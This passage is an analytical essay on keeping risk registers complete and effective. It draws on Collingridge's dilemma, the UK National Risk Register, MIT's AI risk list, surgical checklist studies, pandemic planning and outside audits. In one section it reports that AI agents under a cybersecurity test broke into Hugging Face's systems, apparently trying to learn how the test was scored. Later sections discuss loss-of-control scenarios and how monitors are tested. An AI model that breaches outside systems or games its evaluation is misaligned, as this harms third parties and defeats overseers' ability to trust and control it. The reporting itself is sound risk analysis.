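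More often, a risk is missing from the register even though somebody knows about it. The hospital group had no entry for forged software updates before November 2026, although engineers had long understood the danger. It could have found this risk by asking its suppliers or reading other people's registers.

An entry can also go out of date. When AI agents found weaknesses in old encryption keys that month, the risk source and likelihood in the group's quantum entry needed revising, but the next review was months away. Someone who followed the news and had permission to change the entry could make these revisions without research or imagination.

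### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), explained why people tend to learn about a technology's harms too late. While the technology is new, they can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Its risk register therefore has the fewest entries when mitigation would cost least. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* describes a related pattern in which a technology arrives when little is known about its benefits and risks, and lawmakers then try to catch up.

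Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt (2010) questioned the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. People sometimes know about a harm early. In 1925 American public health experts warned about the dangers of lead in petrol, but they lacked influence, and the US government didn't begin to phase it out until the 1970s. Controlling a technology late can also be fairly easy. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987, only 13 years after the first warning, partly because chemical companies could make substitutes.

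Early control doesn't always require detailed knowledge. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, biologists agreed on containment rules for combining DNA from different organisms, before anyone had been harmed. US authorities began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s as experience accumulated.

The dilemma is therefore a tendency, and its effect varies among frontier technologies. Experts have long understood the danger from quantum computers, so the difficulty is replacing the old encryption in time. With nanomaterials, the difficulty is still that the harm is poorly understood.

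Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Suppose the hospital group is choosing a contract for its diagnostic AI. Under the cheaper contract, the supplier builds the AI into the scanners, and replacing it later would cost $3 million. Keeping the AI separate costs $300,000 more now but lowers the replacement cost to $500,000, so it is worth paying for if the chance of having to replace the AI is above 12% (0.3 ÷ 2.5). The group needs only a rough estimate of how likely a fault is to force a replacement, and doesn't need to know which fault it would be. This reasoning works less well when the first harm is permanent.

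### A simple model of reviews

How often does an owner have to review a register to keep it nearly complete? Suppose that new risks appear at a steady rate of *r* a year, and that reviewers meet every *T* years and catch them all. Just after a review, no risks are missing. The number then rises steadily to *rT* just before the next review, so the average number of unlisted risks is

*rT* / 2.

With six new risks a year, a two-year cycle leaves an average of six off the list, and a quarterly cycle leaves 0.75.

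Reviewers miss some risks, and the reason they miss them matters a great deal. The table shows the average number of unlisted risks under four assumptions, again with six new risks a year. In the third column, each review has a 70% chance of catching any given unlisted risk. In the fourth, reviewers catch everything but take six months to publish the new list. In the last, they never catch 30% of risks, perhaps because nobody on the panel knows the subject. The figures in that column are for ten years after reviews began.

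| Time between reviews | All caught | 70% chance at each review | Six-month delay | 30% never noticed, after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 6 | 11.1 | 9 | 22.2 |
| One year | 3 | 5.6 | 6 | 20.1 |
| Three months | 0.75 | 1.4 | 3.75 | 18.5 |

Frequent reviews help greatly if reviewers miss risks at random, because they get another chance at the next quarterly review. They hardly help if the group has a blind spot, because the same people overlook the same things at every meeting. Such a group would do better to meet less often and invite different people.

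The model also treats all risks as equally important, although one unlisted epidemic matters more than six unlisted nuisances. It assumes that risks arrive steadily, whereas several weaknesses in encryption came to light within a few weeks at the end of 2026. And it ignores the cost of reviews. If each review costs *k* and each unlisted risk costs *h* a year in expected harm, the cheapest interval is

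*T* = √(2*k* / *hr*).

If a review costs $30,000, each unlisted risk causes $10,000 of harm a year, and six new risks appear each year, the group should review its register once a year. If new risks began to appear four times as fast, it should review only twice as often. The least reliable input is *h*, the yearly harm from each unlisted risk, because nobody can say much about the harm from risks they haven't identified.

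Existing entries also go out of date. Suppose a register has 20 entries and something important changes in each about once every two years, at random. With annual reviews, about four entries will be out of date on average.

### What the growth of MIT's list measures

To use the model, an owner needs a value for *r*, and the growth of a large public list seems an obvious source. In August 2024, MIT researchers released a list of 777 AI risks collected from 43 published documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the list now has more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents. The repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) gives approximate figures for each stage, which add up to somewhat more than the published total.

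| Version | Documents added | Risks added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 13 | About 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | About 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | About 200 |

The list's rate of growth seems to depend mostly on which documents the team read and how finely each one divided the subject, so these figures don't necessarily mean that several hundred new AI risks appear every year. The team added nine documents in April 2025 and nine more in December, and the first nine supplied about three times as many risks as the second nine.

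Many of the additions were also older material that the list had not yet included. Of the nine documents added in December 2025, five dated from 2023 or 2024, and one of those five, a UK government discussion paper on frontier AI, was older than the list. The team links each risk to the document it came from, so a danger that ten documents describe can have ten rows.

The number of categories has grown much more slowly. The MIT AI Risk Repository (2024) sorted the risks into 23 subdomains, and there are now 24. The new one covers risks from many AI systems interacting, such as collusion and failures that spread from one system to another. Adding only one category in a year or so suggests that the outline of the subject is fairly stable, though the categories are so broad that a completely new kind of cyberattack would go into an existing one. From the list alone, the number of new risks since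 2024 could be anywhere from one to about 900.

A long public list is still useful for finding known risks missing from a register. When the list first came out, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. A company that copied that framework would therefore have left out many risks that others had already identified.

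Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many risks both have missed. Biologists use this method to count fish, and software engineers use it to estimate how many bugs remain. Suppose the hospital group lists 20 risks and an outside adviser, working separately, lists 15, ten of which are also on the group's list. The group found two-thirds of the adviser's risks, so if those are a fair sample, its 20 are about two-thirds of all the risks, which makes the total about 30. The two lists contain 25 different risks, so about five are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because everyone finds the obvious risks first, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

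### AI in the UK's registers

The UK government has published a National Risk Register since 2008. It is the public version of a classified assessment, and it covers *acute* risks, meaning separate events that may need an emergency response. Since 2023, the government has handled *chronic* risks, which cause harm gradually, through a different process. It has mostly classed AI as a chronic risk.

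| Date | Document | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | National Risk Register | A chronic risk, with no acute entry |
| January 2025 | National Risk Register | A chronic risk, described in a few lines |
| July 2025 | Chronic Risks Analysis | One of 26 chronic risks |
| February 2026 | Science department's AI risk register, as a minister described it | A full range of AI risks, including loss of control |
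| July 2026 | Guide to the National Risk Register | A chronic risk that can worsen acute ones |

The 2023 National Risk Register was the first to feature AI, Tech Monitor reported. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) that AI was not listed among the acute risks, even though it could worsen accidents and cyberattacks. The register grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 89 in 2023 because the government published many entries that it used to keep confidential. As with MIT's list, a longer register doesn't necessarily mean that there are new dangers.

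The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), came out 17 months later. It mentioned that AI might increase harmful misinformation or, if handled badly, reduce economic competitiveness. By then, the government had begun to reassess individual risks whenever the evidence changed, instead of reassessing them all at once. Of the 11 rows in the register's table of key changes since 2023, most record new scenarios or variations, three record new scores, and none records a new risk.

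The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* followed in July 2025. It has separate chapters on AI and engineered biology, but none of its 26 headings mentions quantum computing or nanomaterials by name. The government calls it a snapshot and plans another before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. One of the 26, end-to-end encryption, has no chapter because the analysis was still under review, so the document lists that risk without saying how to deal with it.

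In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), didn't say yes or no in his written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, but said that the science department keeps an AI risk register that covers the "full spectrum" of AI risks and includes such scenarios. The government has therefore considered this risk. But the answer gives no likelihood, mitigation or owner for it, so a hospital or power company that knows of the entry only from this answer can't plan around it.

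The register published in July 2026 has 95 risks. According to the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the government added seven risks and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the UK now relies on them less. The additions include cyberattacks on data infrastructure and on water supplies, but neither the announcement nor the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) mentions loss of control among them. The guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, but whenever officials update an acute entry, they must now show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen it. For example, AI can make cyberattacks faster and help less skilled people carry them out.

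There is a good argument for treating AI this way, because it is a risk source for many different events. A separate entry would also overlap with the entries for cyberattacks, much as two scenarios overlapped in the Unified Control Framework. But if an AI system escaped its developer's control and began to disrupt hospitals, that would be a separate event needing an emergency response, and so would meet the government's definition of an acute risk.

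One of the new entries, "digital resilience failure", shows how long a known risk can take to reach a public list. It draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. The foreword to the January 2025 edition discussed the outage, but the entry did not appear until July 2026. Officials may have added it to the classified version sooner.

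This delay is also a reason not to read too much into the review model. If all seven risks added in 18 months had arisen since the last edition, the register would have been missing 3.5 risks on average. But interference in democracy, another of the seven, was not new in 2025, and risks often enter a register long after they begin.

### What organisations do after AI incidents

A register's list of mitigations can be incomplete too. Saeri and colleagues built their classification of AI mitigations from documents that proposed what organisations should do. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) checked that classification against what organisations reportedly did after something went wrong.

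They took 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article for each. A language model read the articles and extracted every action that somebody took in response. It found at least one in about 6,900 of them. The team then compared these actions with the existing classification, and where they didn't fit, it created new places for them. It added two subcategories to the old categories (incident investigation, and training and support) and four new categories with seven subcategories between them:

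- **Corrective and restrictive actions**, such as switching off a feature or limiting who can use it.
- **Legal and regulatory actions**, such as court rulings and fines.
- **Financial and market measures**, such as compensation.
- **Avoidance and denial.**

The added subcategories account for about 40% of all the labels the team assigned. Depending on the collection, 77% to 81% of the classified incidents had at least one.

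This doesn't mean that the original classification missed 40% of all mitigations. A denial isn't a mitigation, and a lawsuit may not reduce a risk. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that some of their new subcategories partly overlap with old ones. They also note that newspapers report court cases and public statements, while engineers retrain a model or change its monitoring without telling anyone. So the true share of technical fixes is probably higher than the articles suggest. The study records reported actions and promises but doesn't assess whether they worked.

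In a check of 100 articles, a second AI model judged 87% of the extracted statements faithful to the source. Most of the errors were dropped qualifications, such as "the company said".

The first addition is the most useful for someone compiling a register. Switching off a feature after an incident is an obvious mitigation, but it works only if somebody has decided beforehand who may do it and what staff will use instead. The hospital group's incident team can switch off the diagnostic AI, but the group's register doesn't list who would then read the scans.

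Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial blocks or delays the information that regulators, courts and the public need. It does the same to the information that other organisations need for their risk registers. If a supplier denies that its AI has been missing tumours, every hospital using that AI keeps an out-of-date likelihood for missed tumours in its own register.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

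In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated in August, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Had OpenAI listed this kind of event in its published framework?

OpenAI had clearly thought of the danger of a cyberattack that no human directs before the break-in. Its Preparedness Framework set thresholds for cyberattacks and named "long-range autonomy" as one of several subjects for further research, with such an attack as the example. The company also discussed safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Its second framework, published two months before the break-in, included a tier for loss of control.

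But the Preparedness Framework had no entry for agents attacking an outside company during a test inside OpenAI, probably for two reasons. OpenAI limited the framework to severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the break-in was far below that level. Also, at the High level, the safeguards against misuse had to be ready before a model's release, whereas the break-in happened during a test.

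OpenAI could reasonably reply that a framework for catastrophes shouldn't list every security incident, and that its staff may have recorded this one in an internal register. A limit on severity does keep a list short enough to use, but the same path can lead to a small harm or a large one. If agents can get out of a test and into a company that hosts AI models, they might one day get into a hospital or a power company. A developer could keep the limit and still list the smaller event as a warning sign of the larger one.

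Someone who compared the framework with MIT's list would have found headings for AI systems that pursue their own goals, for dangerous abilities such as cyber-offence and, since 2025, for interactions between many AI systems. These headings would have helped them find the right area, but to write a register entry, somebody would still have had to ask what the agents in a particular test could reach and make someone responsible for answering that question.

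### Review triggers

Nobody can make a list complete, but owners can keep the entries they have more up to date. A review trigger is an event, as opposed to a calendar date, that obliges the owner to revise the register. The hospital group could give its quantum entry these triggers:

- A standards body changes its advice about any encryption that the group uses.
- Researchers publish a cheaper way to break that encryption, whatever the method.
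- A supplier can't say when it will update a device.
- An incident happens, at the group or at another hospital, that no entry describes.

In the review model, suppose triggers catch a fraction *q* of new risks immediately and ordinary reviews catch the rest. The average number of unlisted risks falls to (1 − *q*)*rT* / 2. If triggers catch half of new risks, a two-year cycle leaves an average of three risks unlisted, the same as an annual cycle without triggers.

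A trigger that mentioned only quantum computers would not have covered the weaknesses that AI agents found in November 2026. "A cheaper way to break that encryption" would have, because it describes what the mitigation depends on without naming a cause. An owner can write such a trigger by asking what would have to be true for the mitigation to fail.

Triggers have drawbacks too. Somebody has to watch for them, and staff will start to ignore them if they go off every week. Most also cover only what people can describe in advance. The last trigger on the list, however, responds to any surprise, but only after it has harmed someone. It is most useful for risks that begin with minor incidents.

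Different kinds of risk also need different time limits. The UK government assesses the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years and of malicious attacks over two, because attackers' methods change faster than natural hazards do. An organisation could set its review dates the same way, with the shortest intervals for risks that involve an opponent.

### Planned adaptive regulation

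Regulators face the same problem as a register's owner, but they find it harder to change their minds because their rules bind other people. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends making adaptive regulation the default for emerging technologies. Regulators would act on what they know now, plan from the start to review their rules, and revise them as information arrives. According to the paper, this suits new technologies because regulators begin with little information and the technology keeps changing after they make a rule.

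The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for common pollutants every five years in the light of new science, though the agency has often missed the deadline. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that both revised their rules as knowledge improved and worked to produce that knowledge, and found few. Governments often promise to review a rule, but less often pay for the research that would make the review worthwhile.

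Planned revision has disadvantages. A company may hesitate to build a factory if the rules could change in five years, and every review gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule. AI developers have loosened many of the promises in their safety frameworks when revising them, sometimes for good reasons. A regulator can limit these problems by stating in advance what evidence would justify loosening or tightening a rule.

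Learning from experience is also a poor way to handle catastrophes, because the first lesson may come too late. For extreme outcomes, the same paper recommends first specifying the outcomes and then planning with scenarios, so that people can imagine them before they happen. For the worst entries in a register, that means writing the scenario and testing the mitigation before any incident sets off a trigger.

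### Capacities that belong to no entry

In the 2025 edition of its risk register, the UK government accepted that "no risk assessment will ever be able to identify and assess every possible risk". It aims instead to cover a representative range of the dangers facing the country, and uses them to plan for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land and the loss of essential services. It then builds general capacities to deal with those consequences, whatever the cause.

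A list of consequences can be nearly complete even when the list of causes is not. A hospital can lose power in many ways, for example, but it needs much the same generator in all of them. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) describes how the government used its crisis system for storms, two terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on the ship *MV Hondius*. The government helped to evacuate more than 20 British nationals from the ship, and didn't need a register entry for hantavirus on that ship to do so.

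General capacities for responding to AI incidents are less developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists incident response as a research subject, which suggests that organisations can't simply buy a proven method. They also can't do much about a consequence nobody expects. An incident team that knows how to restore files and warn patients may not know what to do about an AI agent still active on somebody else's computers.

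A register with one mitigation per row has no natural place for such capacities. If the hospital group lists its incident team under ransomware, a director who later decides that ransomware is under control may cut the team, which is also the group's only protection against risks that aren't on the list. The group could instead give the team its own line, with an owner and a budget, and justify the cost by the unlisted risks the team covers.

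The group could then test the team with an exercise based on something that isn't in the register, written by an outsider so that nobody can prepare. It could also record whether the register had an entry for each real incident. If three of last year's 12 incidents had none, the board would know that the register misses about a quarter of the group's usual incidents, but it would still know very little about the kind that happen once in 50 years.

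## Whether a register changes what organisations do

Nine of those 12 incidents had an entry and happened anyway. A mitigation can work as intended and still leave some risk, so this isn't always a failure. But the board might also find that an owner never carried out the mitigation, or that the group would have done the same thing without an entry. Either finding would contradict the sixth premise in the case for pairing, which is that an entry leads to action the organisation would otherwise have taken later, less well, or not at all.

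### Ritual and the illusion of control

Drummond (2011), in *MIS and Illusions of Control*, argued that risk registers can seriously mislead managers, who come to treat a partial picture of the organisation as the real thing. Drummond warned that using a register may create an illusion of control, even though diligent use should in theory leave few unpleasant surprises. One example is Toyota, whose register listed the damage that faults in the Prius could do to its reputation, but the company failed to act. In February 2010 Toyota recalled more than 400,000 hybrids, most of them Priuses, to fix their brakes.

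Filling in a register could take the place of doing the mitigation, because completing a row takes an hour and feels like progress, whereas the mitigation may take two years and need money from somebody else's budget. A full mitigation column also gives a director less reason to ask questions than an empty cell would.

Managers also tend to concentrate on familiar risks and disregard the rest, according to *bridging the risk gap*. During assessment, they ignored an average of 18% of the key risks that remained, because they preferred risks they could easily measure. They dropped others later, when they felt powerless or didn't want to commit themselves. Risks from frontier technologies are unfamiliar, hard to measure and often outside the owner's control, so managers could overlook them at any of these stages.

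Defenders of registers replied to Drummond in the same issue of the journal. Budzier (2011), in *The Risk of Risk Registers*, accepted that people can mistake the register for the risks themselves. But Budzier argued that managing risk means managing the discussion rather than the tool, and that a register used with common sense can get departments to debate and cooperate. Liu (2011), in *Mirage Or Implementation Pitfalls*, also defended registers as an effective tool.

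Some experience supports the defenders. Terry Cooke-Davies (2002) studied 136 mostly European projects and found that keeping an adequate, visible risk register was among the factors associated with success. Well-run projects probably keep good registers and do many other things well, so this doesn't show that the registers helped. At Heathrow Airport, the £2.5 billion Terminal 2 project opened on time and to budget. Its managers first policed compliance, but over time they brought suppliers into discussions of risk and paid attention to risks outside their categories.

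Drummond and Budzier agree that a register does nothing by itself, but differ over how much of the danger comes from the register and how much from the people using it. The hospital group could check whose view fits its own case better by recording which budgets, deadlines or designs change as a result of each review meeting. If a year of meetings has changed only the wording of entries, Drummond's criticism applies.

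### What surgeons learned from checklists

Nobody has randomly assigned organisations to keep risk registers or go without. The best evidence on whether a written list changes what people do comes from surgery, where researchers can count deaths. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that a surgical team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity, checks that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics in time, and counts the sponges.

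Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. Because of these results, many health services began to require checklists.

David Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government required hospitals to report how often they used a surgical safety checklist. They compared three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance, and complications hardly changed.

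Later studies were more encouraging. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. In South Carolina, Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths fell at 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme and rose slightly at the state's 44 other hospitals. The hospitals that volunteered and finished may have been improving for other reasons.

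| Study | Design | Size | Deaths without checklist | Deaths with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Before and after, eight countries | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 2014 | Before and after, Ontario | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2015 | Randomised order of adoption, Norway | 2,212 operations without, 2,263 with | 1.6% | 1.0% |
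| Haynes and colleagues, 2017 | Volunteers against other hospitals, South Carolina | 14 hospitals against 44 | 3.38% before the programme | 2.84% after it |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a fall of a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise. They rule out an effect as large as the near-halving in the first study, but not a smaller reduction that would still be useful. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it saved about 64 lives in three months. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, since their death rate was already less than half the original rate in the first study's eight hospitals. Most of the improvement in that study came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. The fall in the four hospitals in richer countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not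 statistically significant.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. Researchers in the first study trained the teams and watched them work, which may have improved the teams' behaviour independently of the list. Ontario's hospitals adopted it under a mandate and reported using it in nearly all operations. But Lucian Leape (2014), a surgeon who studied medical errors, thought the most likely reason for the disappointing result was that many teams hadn't really used it.

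S. P. Pickering and colleagues (2013) saw the same problem at five British hospitals, where they watched 294 operations. Teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of operations, but went through all the information in only 55% of those attempts. They attempted the final check in 9% of operations.

Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) found that patients at a Dutch hospital had less than half the usual odds of dying if their team had completed the whole checklist. Patients whose team had completed only part of it did no better than patients before the checklist was introduced. Some of the difference must come from the patients' condition, because teams are more likely to finish a checklist during a calm, planned operation than while a patient is bleeding to death.

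### Why a register is harder to use than a checklist

A surgical checklist has several advantages over a register of uncertain risks. The team knows the procedure, and there is good evidence for many of the items, such as giving antibiotics shortly before the first cut to reduce infections. Each check takes seconds, and the people who can fix a problem are already in the room. Hospitals also repeat the procedure thousands of times, so researchers can find out whether the list works.

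The head of information security has none of these advantages with the quantum entry. The mitigation takes years, costs $2 million and depends partly on suppliers' staff, and nobody will be able to count the decryptions it prevented. If a government can require a list of proven, nearly free actions and see little change, an entry that recommends an expensive, unproven action may well achieve less.

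However, an owner can turn parts of a register into a checklist. Once the hospital group has decided to replace its encryption, the remaining work is mostly known steps, repeated for each device. The group could require whoever buys a new scanner to confirm that it supports the new encryption, that the supplier can later replace the cipher without replacing the machine, and that the contract sets a date for replacing the cipher. These checks happen while the group still has some power over the supplier. An owner can't write a checklist for a risk that nobody understands yet, because there are no known steps to list.

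### The pandemic that had a plan

The UK's pandemic planning tests the sixth premise more directly, because the government had both a register entry and a national strategy. A few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2020), a professional body, pointed out that the response had gone badly even though the risk had been at the top of the register and officials had drawn up plans. It blamed a lack of engagement and a false sense of security. It argued that staff fill in registers because the risk department tells them to, and that a register is a poor tool for driving action.

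The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. The government had stockpiled antiviral drugs that worked against influenza but not against a coronavirus, and had done much less to prepare for national testing and tracing.

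The register had encouraged this. The 2017 edition listed pandemic influenza, which could kill up to 750,000 people in the UK, separately from new infectious diseases, with up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 belonged under the second entry and killed more than 200,000. Separating the two was reasonable for biologists, but it left planners with one entry that justified a national strategy and another that seemed to need only a few specialist hospital beds.

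The influenza entry did lead to action. The government bought drugs, wrote a strategy and held a large exercise, Cygnus, in 2016. After the exercise, lawyers drafted emergency powers, much of which officials used in the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. So the sixth premise was partly true for influenza, and some of the work was also useful against COVID-19.

The follow-up was weaker. Cygnus produced 22 recommendations, and the government had completed fewer than half of them by June 2020, partly because it had moved staff to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. The strategy had gone nine years without a thorough revision, and ministers largely abandoned it once the pandemic arrived. A register could have listed the strategy as a mitigation throughout those years without anyone noticing that it didn't fit the disease that was to come.

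The Inquiry recommended that the UK stop relying on a single worst-case scenario, hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and bring in outsiders to challenge its plans. An exercise built around a virus that spreads before people feel ill would probably have exposed the gap. South Korea learned of a similar gap from a real outbreak, which gave it a much stronger reason to act than an entry in a risk register. After Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed its laws so that laboratories could get new tests into use quickly, and it was testing widely within weeks of its first Covid-19 cases.

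### When mitigations are secret

Outsiders can't press anyone to carry out a mitigation they can't see. The UK publishes little about how it deals with chronic risks, which is where it mostly puts AI. In a letter to a minister and the chairs of two parliamentary committees, Berry (2026) and three other MPs objected that this secrecy hampers public debate about the country's dependence on foreign technology. They found that the published summary gives little idea of which mitigations the government has identified or whether they are likely to work. They asked for the analysis behind four of the risks, including AI.

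The MPs' main example, that a foreign government could force its companies to cut off digital services to the UK, shows what outsiders can contribute. This risk needs a different mitigation from a cyberattack, although officials might argue that the existing cyberattack entries already cover it. A hospital hit by a cyberattack could switch to a backup system from the same American supplier, but the backup would stop too if the US government had ordered the supplier to cut off service. The MPs say French and German public bodies are adopting open-source software partly for this reason.

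The MPs accept, with good reason, that parts of the analysis may have to stay secret. A list of unfinished mitigations would help an attacker choose a target, companies may not report their weaknesses to a government that publishes them, and officials may write blander assessments if they expect them to be made public.

The harm done by publishing a mitigation depends on how it works. Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about them except the key. The hospital group could therefore announce that its links use quantum-resistant encryption without helping a thief, but it shouldn't publish a list of the scanners that still use the old kind. A government could publish the owner of each risk, the general type of mitigation and the date of its last test, and show the rest to a parliamentary committee with security clearance. This might partly satisfy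 the MPs, who object only to keeping the whole analysis secret.

### Owners and tests

Publicity only helps if someone inside the organisation can act on it. Elmar Kutsch and Mark Hall (2010) warned that registers become box-ticking exercises when their owners cannot really influence the risks. ISO similarly says that a risk owner needs authority as well as accountability. In the hospital group, the head of information security can write "replace the encryption" in the register, but the radiology department may control the scanners and their budget. Radiology has little reason to hurry unless the head of information security can disconnect a scanner whose encryption hasn't been replaced by the deadline, or can escalate to someone with that power.

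The next requirement is to test whether the mitigation operates. Auditors distinguish between a control's design, meaning whether it would work if people followed it, and its operation, meaning whether people did follow it over a period such as six months. A policy that requires new encryption on every link passes the design test, but somebody has to check the links to test its operation.

Sampling can give false reassurance here. Suppose the group has 400 links and an auditor checks 60 at random. The chance of missing every link that still uses the old encryption is only about 4% if there are 20 such links, but about 44% if there are five. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the project has mostly succeeded, but a thief needs only one old link. When a mitigation is meant to stop an opponent, the group should check every link automatically and have the auditor look for links that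 the automatic check leaves out.

The same arithmetic limits tests of AI safeguards. If a monitor catches all of *n* planted examples of dangerous behaviour, a developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/*n* of similar ones. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 examples without a failure, and fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The result applies only to behaviour that resembles the examples, and although a developer can easily generate 30,000 of them, they will resemble real misbehaviour only as far as its staff can imagine it.

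Ziosi and colleagues list failures of implementation as one of three kinds of open problem in frontier AI risk management. In these cases, experts agree on what developers should do and the practice fits established standards, but developers don't carry it out properly. More research on mitigations won't solve this kind of problem, but testing what developers do might.

### Outside audit

An outside auditor is less likely to share the owner's blind spots and has less to lose by reporting a failure, unless the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%.

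For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors working under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution. So outside audits can change what companies do, but much depends on who appoints and pays the auditor. Factory pollution is also easier to check than an AI model, because another technician can measure the same smokestack and show that the auditor lied.

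AI developers are about to try outside audit on a larger scale. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks whether the controls operate, an outside auditor who assesses them independently, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

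This is a sensible design, and its second and third layers address the question most registers leave out. It is also voluntary: Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

The Accord had no deadlines until the White House announced them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments for each company. The third column below adds what each commitment would leave unsettled.

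| Deadline | Commitment | What meeting it would leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can overrule anyone |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see and publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Whether the controls will work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Whether the standards are strict enough |
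| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the Accord | What the committee will do about failures |

A company could meet all five deadlines before an auditor had tested a single control. Stan reported that, as of 6 December, the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to apply. This could turn out well if the auditors help make the standards testable, but it could also mean that each company writes its own standards and then passes an audit against them.

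One of the commitments does closely match a known risk. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the planned controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents gained this kind of access when they broke into Hugging Face in July. An auditor could test such a control by making a forbidden system reachable from a model's test environment, then checking whether the model enters it and whether anyone notices.

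The Accord allows for its measures to become law later. The EU's code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53 already make some developers' promises enforceable. Experience in Gujarat suggests that legislators who want to go further should start with how companies choose and pay their auditors.

### Stop conditions

An audit finding doesn't change what a company does if the company can note it and continue. A stop condition is a rule, agreed in advance, that a certain result halts the activity until the problem is fixed. As Mascellino describes them, the Accord's four layers require companies to fix the issues they find but don't require them to stop anything in the meantime.

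Toyota's factories have had a stop condition for decades. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, and the line stops if the team can't fix the fault in time. The worker doesn't need to estimate how severe the fault is or persuade a committee. The Prius entry apparently had no such condition, so Toyota could keep selling the finished car while a concern about it stayed in the register.

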